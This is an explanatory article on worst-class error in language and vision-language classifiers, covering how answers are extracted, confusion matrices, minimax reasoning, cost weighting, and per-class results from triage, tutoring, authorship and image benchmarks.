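# Worst-class error in language and vision-language models that choose from a fixed set of answers

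## What is worst-class error in a task with a fixed set of answers?

Worst-class error is a classifier's highest error rate on any single class. A classifier is any system that sorts inputs into a fixed list of answers, and each answer is a class. To find the worst-class error, a tester takes the inputs that truly belong to each class, calculates the share that the system labels wrongly, and keeps the largest share. Developers build language models and vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, mainly to produce open-ended text, but much of their practical use involves choosing from a fixed list.

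A typical case is message triage, where a clinic decides how quickly each patient's message needs attention. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses four classes: self-care, schedule-visit, urgent-clinician-review (within 24 to 48 hours) and emergency-referral. Every message gets exactly one label, which names the response the message calls for, not the illness behind it. Similarly, a content moderation platform might sort posts into "acceptable", "spam", "harassment" and "threat of violence", and use the label to decide whether a post stays up. In image recognition the list can be much longer. ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of test photographs, has 1,000 classes. In all these tasks the list is the same for every input, so "emergency-referral" means the same thing for every message.

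### How a model arrives at one answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The most direct way to get a class from the model is to use these probabilities. The tester writes a prompt that contains the message and the possible labels and ends where the answer should begin. The tester then looks up the probabilities of the label words, divides each by their sum, and picks the label with the largest result. *COBias and Debias* (Lin and You, 2024) classifies news articles this way. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "Business", 0.10 to "Tech", 0.05 each to "World" and "Sports", and the remaining 0.50 to words that are not labels. Dividing by the sum gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the answer is "Business". This method always yields a class, even when the model puts most of its probability on words that are not labels.

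The alternative is to let the model write its answer and pass the text to a parser, a program that looks for one of the labels. This is often the only option with commercial models. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested triage on messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The commercial models in their set-up returned a yes-or-no hazard flag without a probability.

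The two methods can give different answers for the same model. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the answer the model then wrote, and found that they differed more than 60% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat, a chat model from Meta. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when judged by its first token and 50.8% when judged by its written text. For Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2, the scores were 53.2% and 53.6%. These are small, old models and the gap may well differ for newer ones, but a class accuracy always describes a model combined with a particular method of reading its answers.

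CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and later models of the same type such as SigLIP write nothing. They consist of an image encoder and a text encoder, which training has adjusted so that a picture and its caption come out as similar vectors (lists of numbers). To classify, the tester turns each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a suspension bridge" and runs it through the text encoder, which gives one vector per class. It is standard to average over several caption templates. The photograph goes through the image encoder, and the answer is the class whose vector lies closest in direction to the image vector:

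predicted class = the class c with the largest cos(v, t(c))

Here v is the image vector, t(c) is the text vector for class c, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The answer is always on the list, because the model compares the image only with the classes listed.

A generative vision-language model, such as GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL, takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of putting the question to such models on ImageNet:

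- Closed-world: the prompt contains all 1,000 class names and asks for one.
- Multiple-choice: the prompt offers four names, one of them correct.
- Open-world: the prompt gives no list. The model names what it sees, and a text encoder finds the class name nearest to that wording.

Multiple-choice questions overstate the model's accuracy because it has to reject only three wrong options instead of 999. The size of the overstatement depends on how those three are chosen. When the researchers drew them from classes that are easy to confuse with the right one, accuracy was 10–15% lower than when they drew them at random.

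### From the confusion matrix to worst-class error

Once every test input has a true class and a predicted class, the results fit into a table, the confusion matrix. Each row is a true class and each column a predicted one. Lin and You give this one for Llama-2-13B, a Meta model of 2023, on 5,000 news articles:

| True class | World | Sports | Business | Tech | Total | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
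| World | 1,093 | 64 | 126 | 3 | 1,286 | 85% |
| Sports | 9 | 1,247 | 14 | 0 | 1,270 | 98% |
| Business | 25 | 4 | 1,167 | 8 | 1,204 | 97% |
| Tech | 156 | 27 | 822 | 235 | 1,240 | 19% |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Write n(i, j) for the number of examples of true class i that the model labels j, n(i) for the total of row i, N for the whole test and K for the number of classes. Then:

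- class accuracy: A(i) = n(i, i) / n(i)
- average accuracy = (n(1, 1) + … + n(K, K)) / N
- balanced accuracy = (A(1) + … + A(K)) / K
- worst-class error = 1 − the smallest A(i)

Class accuracy is also called recall, or sensitivity in medical papers when the class is the condition being looked for. It is easy to confuse with precision, which is the share of items assigned to a class that belong to it, calculated down a column instead of along a row. Llama-2-13B labeled 97% of the business articles Business, but only 55% of the articles it labeled Business were about business, because it also gave that label to 822 technology articles.

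In this table, the average accuracy is 75% (3,742 out of 5,000). Balanced accuracy is also 75% because the four classes are almost the same size. The worst-class error is 81%.

*Bounding the Worst-class Error* (Saito, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example. A medical image classifier has an error rate of 10% on healthy tissue, 10% on benign tumours and 40% on malignant ones. The balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) is (10 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 20%, and the worst-class error is 40%. The ordinary average error depends on how many images of each kind the test contains. If each kind makes up a third of the images, it is also 20%. If malignant tumours make up only 2%, it drops to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 40 = 10.6%, although the classifier still gets 40% of malignant tumours wrong.

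Real triage data are about that lopsided. In Basu and colleagues' test, physicians found a hazard in 165 of 2,000 messages. The following percentages come from their published counts. A prompt told the three commercial models to put patient safety first. The logistic regression is a simple statistical model that uses the words in the message.

| System | Average accuracy | Accuracy on hazards | Accuracy on harmless messages | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class error |
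|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 1.8% | 99.5% | 50.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.4% | 29.7% | 87.1% | 58.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 32.1% | 86.3% | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| Logistic regression | 16.5% | 97.0% | 9.3% | 53.1% | 90.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average accuracy of the four but missed 162 of the 165 hazards. In the bottom row, the harmless class has the higher error. At its chosen threshold, the logistic regression caught nearly every hazard but raised an alarm on 1,665 of the 1,835 harmless messages. Worst-class error treats these two failures alike, although a missed emergency and a needless alarm are not equally harmful.

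### Answers that are not on the list

When a model writes its answer as text, the answer may not match any class. Kisel and colleagues gave four models the full list of ImageNet class names and counted the replies that were not on it. These made up 0.9% of replies for InternVL3.5, 5.3% for GPT-4o, 10.5% for Qwen3-VL and 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. Some were close to a listed name, such as "American Cocker Spaniel" where the list had "Cocker Spaniel".

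The sound rule is to count such a reply as an error of the true class. The confusion matrix gets one more column, "no valid answer", and n(i) still covers the whole row. *TIPS* (2026), a study of how to detect ill-posed questions, similarly counts its prompted models' invalid replies as errors over all test examples and reports the share of valid replies separately. Zhou and Li leave unreadable replies out of their scores, which has a limited effect because these made up at most 2.7% of any model's replies. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can review formal mathematics, counts failed replies against accuracy but leaves them out of recall, so its recall is higher than class accuracy as defined above whenever a reply fails.

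A model's score can change greatly depending on whether items with unreadable output are counted. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) reports scores both ways for models that often gave unreadable output. On one task, a model called AffectGPT produced readable output for 17% of the items. It scored 27.38 on those items and 4.64 on all items.

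Unreadable answers can sharply lower accuracy on a small class even when their overall rate looks tolerable. Suppose a model is given 26 emergencies, the number in Zhou and Li's test set, and labels 15 correctly, mislabels 5 and gives no readable answer for 6. Its accuracy on the class is 75% (15/20) if the 6 are left out and 58% (15/26) if they count as errors. Unreadable answers need not be spread evenly over the classes. If a model declines to discuss suicide, for instance, most of its unreadable answers would be on emergencies. The rate also depends on the material. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser could not read 5.2% of the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC-Easy, a school science test, and 47.4% on the much harder MMLU-Pro.

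A tester may instead map an off-list reply to the nearest class name, as Kisel and colleagues do in one version of their closed-world test. This is legitimate if the tester fixes the rule in advance and the rule does not use the true label, because the mapping is then part of the classifier. A clinic could also send every unreadable reply to a nurse. The patient is then safe, but the model has still not classified the message as an emergency, so the tester should report the share of messages sent to the nurse alongside the class accuracy.

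### Class, option position, group and prompt wording

Researchers also report the worst option position, the worst demographic group and the worst prompt wording, and these are easy to confuse with the worst class.

Option position causes the most confusion, because accuracy on one position of a multiple-choice test looks like a class accuracy. In a triage task where B always stands for "urgent", low accuracy on answer B means that the model misses messages that need urgent review. In a general knowledge test, B may be a chemical formula in one question and the date of a treaty in the next, so the questions whose correct answer is B have only the letter in common. If the test makers placed the answers at random, those questions are on average as hard as the rest, and any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from a preference for or against that letter or position.

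*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed how large such a preference can be by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. On the same questions, llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% with all the correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, make the argument exact. They ask each question several times and rotate the options, so that every option appears once at every letter. On some questions the model picks the same option text under every rotation. It is then right every time or wrong every time, and such a question adds the same amount to the accuracy at each letter. This gives:

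accuracy with the correct answer at letter j = S + F × h(j)

S is the share of questions that the model always gets right, F is the share on which its choice changes with the order of the answers, and h(j) is its accuracy on those changeable questions when the correct answer is at letter j. Only h(j) depends on the letter, so the changeable questions account for the entire gap in accuracy between letters. If S is 0.5, F is 0.3 and h runs from 0.7 at A to 0.3 at D, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 71% at A and 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 59% at D.

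If a class always appears in the same position, a test can't separate the effects of the two. Suppose that a triage prompt always lists emergency-referral as option D and that the model rarely picks it. The model may have trouble recognizing emergencies, or it may tend to avoid option D. Rotating the labels can distinguish these causes. If the model still rarely picks emergency-referral when it is option A, the weakness is tied to the class. If the model instead rarely picks whichever class is now option D, the weakness is tied to the position.

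Demographic groups differ from classes because they divide the test by who sent each message rather than by its right answer. Basu and colleagues report accuracy on hazards separately by sex and by race and ethnicity, and the gap between the best and worst subgroups. They attach a warning to any subgroup with fewer than 30 hazards. Accuracy can be equal across groups and still be low, as when a model finds only 2% of hazards for both men and women.

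A model's performance can depend on how the tester or user words the prompt. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, collected user queries with the same meaning but different wording. Llama-2-70B-chat's performance differed by 45.48 percentage points between the best and worst wordings, and was 9.38% on the worst. These were general requests to a chatbot, so the gap may be a different size in classification tasks. In a classification task, each wording produces its own confusion matrix, and the weakest class may differ between wordings. Averaging each class's error over all wordings and then taking the worst class gives a figure no higher, and often lower, than the highest class error found under any wording.

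## Why judge a classifier by its worst class rather than its average?

Average error measures a classifier only on the mix of classes in the test. A developer might look at the worst class instead because the mix in deployment is unknown, because some errors do more harm than others, because a hostile user can choose which class to send, or because the people in the failing class have their own claim to be classified accurately. These reasons are independent, and some support a slightly different rule from minimizing the largest class error.

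### When nobody knows how common each class will be

Write R(k) for the error rate on class k and π(k) for the share of inputs that belong to class k once the classifier is in use. The shares add up to 1, and the average error in use is the sum of π(k) × R(k) over all classes. Then:

max over k of R(k) = max over all mixes π of Σ π(k) × R(k)

The proof takes two lines:

1. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no mix gives an average error above the largest class error.
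2. A mix that consists entirely of the worst class gives exactly that error.

Worst-class error is therefore the average error under the least favourable mix of classes. The tumour classifier has error rates of 10%, 10% and, for malignant tumours, 40%, so its average error is 20% when the three classes are equally common. The average rises to 1 + 1 + 32 = 34% when malignant tumours make up 80% of the images and the other two classes 10% each. If every image shows a malignant tumour, the average is 40%, the highest any mix can produce.

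Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, apply the same identity to groups, where a group is a label combined with some other attribute, such as "waterbird photographed on land". They train models to make the largest group loss as small as possible. With one group per class, this means minimizing the largest class loss.

The identity assumes label shift, meaning that the class shares change but the examples within each class stay the same. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) give the example of a vehicle detection camera, where the mix of objects changes constantly as the car crosses a city. They also report that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, had an average error of about 24% on ImageNet but about 80% on some classes. Its average error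 could therefore rise sharply if those classes became more common.

The assumption can easily fail. A cancer hospital sees a larger share of malignant tumours than a general hospital, but it may also see smaller or more unusual ones, because other hospitals send it the cases they couldn't diagnose. The 40% error rate then no longer holds for that class, and the average error in use could be higher than 40%.

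The argument also holds only if the mix of classes can change a lot. If a hospital knows that malignant tumours make up between 2% and 10% of its images, the average error must lie between 10.6% and 13%. The worst-class error of 40% would be a poor estimate of that average.

### When some errors do more harm

Average error gives a missed cancer the same weight as a healthy scan labelled "benign tumour", although missing a cancer is more dangerous. This is why Saito and colleagues call a 40% error rate on malignant tumours unacceptable.

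Content moderation has the same problem. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models labelled 500 Bengali social media posts and marked 14 of them as hateful on average, where human annotators had marked 46. If the human labels are right, the models found at most 30% of the hateful posts (14 of 46), yet their average accuracy could have been as high as 93.6%.

Unequal harm is a reason to weight errors by their harm rather than to use worst-class error, and the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer has three versions of the tumour classifier and tests each on 10,000 images, 200 of them malignant. In the last column, a missed malignant tumour counts as 100 and any other error as 1.

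| Version | Error on healthy / benign / malignant | Average error | Worst-class error | Missed malignant tumours | Other errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% / 10% / 40% | 10.6% | 40% | 80 | 980 | 8,980 |
| B | 15% / 15% / 10% | 14.9% | 15% | 20 | 1,470 | 3,470 |
| C | 20% / 20% / 5% | 19.7% | 20% | 10 | 1,960 | 2,960 |

A has the lowest average error, B the lowest worst-class error and C the lowest total harm. B would do the least harm if a missed malignant tumour did as much harm as between 8 and 49 other errors. A developer who picks B for its worst-class error is in effect assuming a ratio in that range, probably without discussing it. The worst class may also be the less harmful one, as with the logistic regression in Basu and colleagues' triage test, which failed mostly on harmless messages.

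Often nobody can agree on a ratio for weighing one type of error against another. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, suggested that it may be desirable to limit one type of error when the types differ in kind, for instance when one may cause deaths and the others only lose money. A hospital could require that a classifier miss no more than 10% of malignant tumours, then choose the one with the lowest average error among those that qualify, which here is B.

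### When an opponent chooses the class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, point out that an attacker can target the most vulnerable class, which would be especially dangerous if that class were "human" in a self-driving car's vision system. Some attackers need no technical skill. If a platform's filter has separate classes for investment scams, fake job adverts and phishing links, a fraudster can try all three and continue with whichever gets through. The mix of fraud then shifts towards the class the filter catches least often, so the least favourable mix becomes a realistic forecast.

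Wald described every statistical decision as a game of this kind. The experimenter chooses a decision rule, Nature chooses the true state of the world, and a minimax rule makes the largest expected loss over all those states as small as possible. He admitted that we can hardly say Nature wants to maximize the loss, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has chosen. Fraudsters do want to maximize the loss, but the analogy fits tumours less well, because cancer does not become more common when a classifier is bad at spotting it.

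Even against a real opponent, the class with the highest error may be the wrong one to look at. A fraudster gains when the filter lets a banned post through but not when it blocks a harmless one, so the relevant figure is the highest error among the banned classes. An opponent can also reword posts within a class, which breaks the label-shift assumption. The error measured on ordinary posts is then lower than the error on the opponent's posts.

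### What the person in the failing class can claim

If a model labels a patient's chest pain "self-care", its high accuracy on sore throats doesn't help that patient. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) connect this concern to the philosopher John Rawls in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. Rawls's difference principle favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Li, Namkoong and Xia apply it by treating a model's errors as something to be shared out among people.

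However, a class often isn't a group of people. The same patient may send a self-care message in March and an emergency message in June. Before she knows which messages she will need to send, she might reasonably prefer the classifier with the lowest expected harm over all of them, which depends on how common each class is and how harmful each kind of error is.

Her claim is stronger if the same people always end up in the failing class, such as patients with a chronic illness that the model misses. Poor results for one group can also lead to worse ones. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give the example of voice assistants. Speakers with minority accents get poor results and use the system less, so the developer collects less of their speech and the gap grows. For many of ImageNet's classes, though, there may be no such claim, because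 confusing two breeds of terrier in a test photograph wrongs nobody.

### Splitting and merging classes

Worst-class error depends on how the tester defines the classes. Suppose two thirds of malignant tumours are of a common type, which the classifier misses 20% of the time, and one third are of a rare type, which it misses 80% of the time. Scored as a single class, malignant tumours have an error rate of 40%. If the tester scores the two types separately, the worst-class error rises to 80%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Merging classes can lower the error. If the tester combines benign and malignant tumours into one class, "tumour", confusing the two no longer counts as an error.

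The list of answers should have a separate class for each action. Zhou and Li's triage labels are divided this way, so merging "urgent-clinician-review" with "self-care" would make the system useless, even if it improved the score. It is safe to merge two classes that lead to exactly the same response.

Worst-class accuracy can still miss failures within a class. One of Sagawa and colleagues' tasks had just two labels, waterbird and landbird. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. The smallest combination, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. Per-class accuracy would have averaged the easy and hard backgrounds together.

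Li and colleagues avoid fixed lists of groups by taking the worst case over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. The tester chooses the attributes that can define a subpopulation. In one of their examples, a model predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and its error differs significantly between combinations of age and race. For this model they suggest α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

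With α = 1 this measure is the ordinary average, and lowering α moves it towards the worst case. For version A above, with the true class as the only attribute and malignant tumours at 2% of images, α = 5% gives (2 × 40 + 3 × 10) / 5 = 22%. Somebody still has to choose α and the attributes, so the measure is still partly arbitrary, but a minimum group size is easier to argue about than a list of categories.

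### Classes that the input does not separate

A message that says only "my stomach hurts" could come from someone who ate too much or from someone with appendicitis. In the extreme case, two classes produce exactly the same messages. If a classifier labels a share q of these messages "emergency" and the rest "self-care", its error is 1 − q on emergencies and q on self-care. These errors add up to 100%, so the larger one is at least 50% however the classifier is trained. Real classes usually overlap only in part. Benz and colleagues found that "cat" and "dog" had the lowest accuracy in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and they suggest this is because the two look similar.

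Training a classifier to minimize its worst-class error can harm the other classes when one class is very hard to improve. Słowik and Bottou describe a group of examples that is hard for a known reason, such as bad cameras. Because this group has the highest error, the training concentrates on it alone. This can improve the group slightly while making every other group's error nearly as high.

Their remedy is to find the lowest error r(k) that the developer could reach on each group in isolation, and then to minimize the largest excess, R(k) − r(k). This makes sense for cameras or accents, but it doesn't carry over directly to classes, because r(k) would always be zero. For example, a classifier that always answers "malignant" makes no errors on malignant tumours.

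The reference has to come from another source, such as specialists who sort the same images into the same three classes. If they miss 35% of malignant tumours and misclassify 5% of the images in each of the other two classes, version A's error rate is 5 points higher than theirs on every class. Its 40% error rate on malignant tumours then mostly reflects how hard those images are to classify.

That would not make 40% acceptable. Słowik and Bottou advise developers to check first whether the best achievable results are good enough, which is a value judgement they expect to be controversial. If the results fall short, the developer should look for the cause in the data or the model, since a worst-case objective won't help. In triage, the remedy may be to ask the patient another question.

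### Known frequencies and known costs

Wald considered minimax rules reasonable when probabilities for the possible states of the world don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them, which he thought was the usual case. When the experimenter does know them, Wald regarded the Bayes solution, the rule with the lowest average loss under those probabilities, as optimal.

He also showed that under general conditions a minimax rule is a Bayes solution for the least favourable set of probabilities. So a developer who minimizes worst-class error is still minimizing an average, but with weights that nobody chose explicitly. Of the three versions in the table, B has the lowest average error when malignant tumours make up between 14% and 50% of images. Picking B for its worst-class error amounts to acting as if the share were in that range, which is a mistake if the true share is 2% and all errors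 are equally bad.

Some approaches fall between judging by the average and judging by the worst class. Zhang and colleagues note that the full worst case may be too pessimistic, and they describe a milder version in which no class makes up more than 1/m of the inputs. The worst average error is then the mean of the m largest class errors. For version A with a cap of one half, that is (40 + 10) / 2 = 25%. Their own method instead limits how far the class mix can move from the training frequencies. The minimax risk classifiers in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) take the worst case only over distributions that agree, within a margin, with averages estimated from the training data.

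If the harm caused by errors in each class is known, the developer can also multiply each class's error by that harm before taking the largest. These versions largely answer the objection, but someone has to choose the cap, the distance or the harm weights, and the result can be sensitive to that choice.

### Making good classes worse

A classifier with a 40% error rate on all three classes has the same worst-class error as version A, although it is clearly worse. It would score better than version A on a measure of inequality alone. *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* (2026) applies an index of income inequality to class accuracies, and that index is zero whenever the accuracies are equal, however low they are.

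Wald's concept of admissibility deals with this case. A rule is inadmissible if another rule is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Version A matches the 40/40/40 classifier on malignant tumours and beats it on the other two classes, so the developer can discard the 40/40/40 classifier. In practice, when two classifiers tie on the worst class, it is enough to compare their average errors.

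Admissibility does not rule out a classifier with 38% error on every class, which is better than A by worst-class error. On the 10,000 images, it would find 4 more malignant tumours than A but make 2,744 more errors on the other classes. It is hard to imagine a hospital accepting that trade. Słowik and Bottou warn that people may refuse to use a system whose average performance has dropped too far, in which case the weak class gains nothing either. The loss in average accuracy can be much smaller in practice. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' text experiments, accuracy on the worst group rose by 11.7 points while average accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

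### Criterion, constraint or diagnostic

It is right to minimize worst-class error when the mix of classes could be almost anything or an opponent controls it, errors on the different classes do roughly equal harm, and a competent person could tell the classes apart from the same input. A filter for several kinds of fraud nearly meets these conditions, as long as the platform separately limits how many harmless posts it blocks.

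In triage and tumour classification, by contrast, the developer has at least a rough idea of the class frequencies and knows that errors on one class are far worse than errors on the others. It then makes more sense to set a ceiling on that class's error, probably with looser ceilings on the others, and to choose the classifier with the lowest average error or the least total harm from errors among those that stay below the ceilings. Saito and colleagues likewise train their models to keep worst-class error under a bound rather than drive it to zero, which leads to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples closely and does worse on new ones. The ceiling has to be achievable with the information in the inputs. Otherwise the only classifier that meets a strict limit on missed emergencies may be one that calls nearly everything an emergency.

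The worst class is useful mainly as a diagnostic when the list of classes is as long as ImageNet's, where some classes are nearly indistinguishable and most matter little. A developer should look at it to find out whether the images, the labels or the model are at fault, but should not choose between two models on its error rate alone. The same applies to any class with too few test examples to measure that rate reliably.

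## How unevenly do errors fall across classes?

How unevenly errors fall across classes depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, a good image model can be at least 97% accurate on every class. On a long list of similar classes, such as car models, a model may get some classes almost entirely wrong while its average accuracy is still fairly high. Language models often favour one answer, and most of their errors on the other classes come from choosing it. Attacks that deliberately alter an image reduce accuracy much more on some classes than on others, and the usual training against such attacks can widen the gap.

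### One answer that absorbs the errors

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked three language models why pupils had gone wrong in online maths lessons. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, each from the second tier of its company's range. Each of the 100 test items was transcribed dialogue leading up to a pupil's faulty answer. The models chose from six labels, five for kinds of difficulty and one, "not applicable", for dialogues with too little evidence for a diagnosis. The prompt defined the labels and gave 17 worked examples.

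Two of the labels are easy to confuse. A "procedural slip" means the pupil chose the right method but made a mistake carrying it out, while a "conceptual gap" means the pupil has a wrong idea about the mathematics. Only six of the 100 items were procedural slips, so the three models gave 18 answers on them in total. Of these, 4 were correct (22%), 11 were "conceptual gap" (61%) and 3 were something else. If each model had got one more of these items right, the class accuracy would have been 39%.

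The result for "not applicable" is more reliable because it comes from 21 items and 63 answers. The models were right in 40% of these answers and wrongly chose "conceptual gap" in another 35%. One recording cut off in the middle of a pupil's calculation, so nobody could know the pupil's final answer, but all three models chose "conceptual gap".

"Conceptual gap" was the most common wrong answer for every other class. It accounted for 11 of the 14 errors on procedural slips (79%). A tutoring program that relied on these labels would often reteach an idea to a pupil who already understood it and had only made an arithmetic slip. Llama-2-13B showed the same pattern on news articles, where 82% of its errors on technology articles were "Business".

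Cohn and colleagues don't report average accuracy. They use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.597 for Gemini, 0.559 for Claude and 0.524 for GPT. If a model used every label as often as the humans did, c would be 0.28 and these values would correspond to accuracies of 66% to 71%. The models overused the most common label, "conceptual gap", which raises c, so their actual accuracies were probably a little higher. An average of about 70% would not show that the models missed most procedural slips.

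Taking the majority answer from several models didn't help. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.568, lower than Gemini's alone. The models agreed with each other much more closely (0.755 to 0.781) than with the humans, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 0.594 at maximum reasoning effort, so more capability made little difference to overall agreement. The figures for individual classes cover only the first three models.

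The human labels are also open to doubt. The two researchers who labelled the items initially disagreed on 29 of them (kappa 0.588) and settled these by discussion, without seeing the models' answers. A transcript also leaves out the pupil's written work and tone of voice. A different pair of experts might therefore have agreed with the models on some of the apparent errors, but this would not easily explain why the errors lean so strongly towards one label.

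### Different models, different weak classes

The task does not always determine which class has the highest error rate. *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested six small language models on simple comparisons. Each prompt showed how many similar users had liked each of two items, and the model had to say whether the left item had more support, the right item had more, or the two were tied. Of the 258 comparisons, 54 were ties.

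Balanced accuracy over the three answers ranged from 23.9% to 48.0%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%, so the lowest result was worse than not reading the prompt at all. The failures differed between models:

- Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, got none of the 54 ties right. It chose the first alternative in 79.1% of all comparisons.
- Qwen3-4B chose the first alternative in 95.0% of comparisons, which leaves only 13 other answers. If left and right winners were about equally common, it can have been right on at most 8% of the cases where the answer was "right" or "tie".
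- Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B had the opposite problem. They answered "tie" in 80.4% and 74.5% of the cases where one item clearly had more support. Their accuracy on "left" and "right" taken together was therefore at most 19.6% and 25.5%.

Ties make up 21% of the comparisons, so a model that never recognizes one could still have an average accuracy of 79%.

In this task, "left" and "right" are positions as well as classes, unlike "tie", so low accuracy on "right" may only reflect a preference for the first position. A model without this preference could be equally accurate on "left" and "right" and still miss every tie.

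It is also unclear how much this failure matters in practice. Chen and Li examined whether such tests help a developer decide how to feed user data to a recommender. They compared a program that chose the method without the test results with one that also used them. The second did no better. Its score on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.0019 lower (95% interval for the difference: −0.0046 to 0.0004). The same language models ranked items much better when the prompt contained counts from similar users than when it contained counts from random ones (0.523 against 0.423), so the counts were evidently useful to models that did badly at comparing them in the test. Zero accuracy on a class in an artificial exercise is a reason to test the model on the real task, but it can't replace that test.

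### When the input says almost nothing

In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three older open models (Mixtral-8x7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) a blog post and a list of anonymous author labels, and asked who wrote the post. The prompt included no other writing by any of the authors. Each author contributed ten posts, so the classes were equally common.

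| Candidate authors | Posts | Accuracy expected by chance | Mixtral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 50 | 20.0% | 22.0% | 28.0% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| 15 | 150 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

For Mixtral with 15 authors, the paper's text gives 4.6% instead of 3.3%. With either figure, most of the results are close to chance.

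Guessing can produce an uneven spread of answers, though. When choosing among 10 authors, Mixtral favoured a single author, Gemma favoured a small group, and Qwen nearly always chose one of a few names and never chose most of the others. Mixtral's answers became more concentrated as the list grew from 3 to 15 authors.

Average accuracy doesn't show how unevenly errors fall across authors. Suppose a model can't infer anything about the author from a post, and it names author i in a share q(i) of cases whoever wrote the post. Its accuracy on author i is then q(i). These shares add up to 1, so their average, the balanced accuracy over K authors, is always 1/K. With ten authors, a model that names each equally often is right on 10% of each author's posts, so its worst-class error is 90%. If the model instead splits its guesses equally between two authors, it is right on 50% of the posts by those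 two and on none by the other eight. Its balanced accuracy is still 10%, but its worst-class error is 100%.

This is an extreme case, because the labels carried no information about style. It shows where a model's answers go when the input doesn't settle the matter, and something similar could happen to the unclear messages in a triage task. The concentration also persisted when the models had more to work with. In a later experiment with ten authors and three posts each, the prompt included a writing sample from every author. Qwen got up to 13 of the 30 posts right (43.3%). Its macro-F1 in those runs was at most 36.1%. Macro-F1 is the mean over classes of

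F1(i) = 2 × c(i) / (p(i) + n(i))

where c(i) is the number of correct answers for author i, p(i) the number of times the model names that author and n(i) the number of posts the author wrote. If Qwen had named every author exactly three times, F1(i) would equal the accuracy on that author, and macro-F1 would also be 43.3%. The lower figure means that Qwen still named some authors more often than others.

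The effect was stronger for Mixtral in one run where the prompt described each author's style instead of giving a sample. Mixtral got 5 of 30 posts right, with a macro-F1 of only 6.7%. The formula gives about that score if Mixtral divided all its answers among two or three of the ten authors.

### Long lists of images

For vision-language models, a good source of per-class figures is a paper on a different subject. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, started with eight copies of CLIP's image encoder, each with further training on one dataset, and combined their parameters into one encoder that handles all eight. Each dataset kept its own final layer, which turns the image vector into class scores, so the model no longer compares images with captions. Xia then calculated the accuracy on every class:

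| Dataset | Classes | Test images per class (mean) | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst class | Classes below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 0 |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 10 | 270 | 98.4% | 94.4% | 0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 294 | 96.3% | 64.4% | 0 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 45 | 140 | 93.2% | 68.5% | 0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 2,603 | 92.2% | 89.3% | 0 |
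| Stanford Cars (car models) | 196 | 41 | 84.3% | 17.2% | 5 |
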